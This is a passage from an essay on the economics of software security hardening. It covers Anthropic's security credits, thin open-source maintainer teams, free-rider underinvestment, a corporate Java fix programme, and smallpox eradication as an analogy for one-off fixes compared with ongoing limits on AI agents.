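| Software fixes | Checking reports, writing and installing fixes | Maintainers and users |
| Two-person rule | A second person's time | The employer |

For Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source organizations. The credits pay mainly for computation, which is no longer the scarce resource, and they cost Anthropic less than their listed price. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces another $35 million, also in credits. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* reports that 11 of 23 critical open-source projects on one list have only one or two maintainers.

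Suppose 100 companies use the same free program. A flaw in it would cost each company $2,000 on average, and repairing it would cost $50,000. The repair would save the companies $200,000 in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. Nagaraj and Lee derive the same problem formally, showing that firms that can infect one another invest too little in prevention and that the shortfall grows with how far a failure at one firm would spread. They take this as a case for regulation.

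Paying customers can organize some repairs themselves. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a programme in which IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws and adapted the fixes to the old versions that companies still run. Users outside the programme have to wait for the public release.

When hardening succeeds completely, it can save far more than it costs. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, and the World Health Organization estimates that it saves more than $1 billion a year. After eradication, countries could stop routine vaccination and needed only to keep vaccine stockpiles in case laboratory samples escape. By contrast, a company that relies on caps has to enforce them on every agent for as long as it uses agents.
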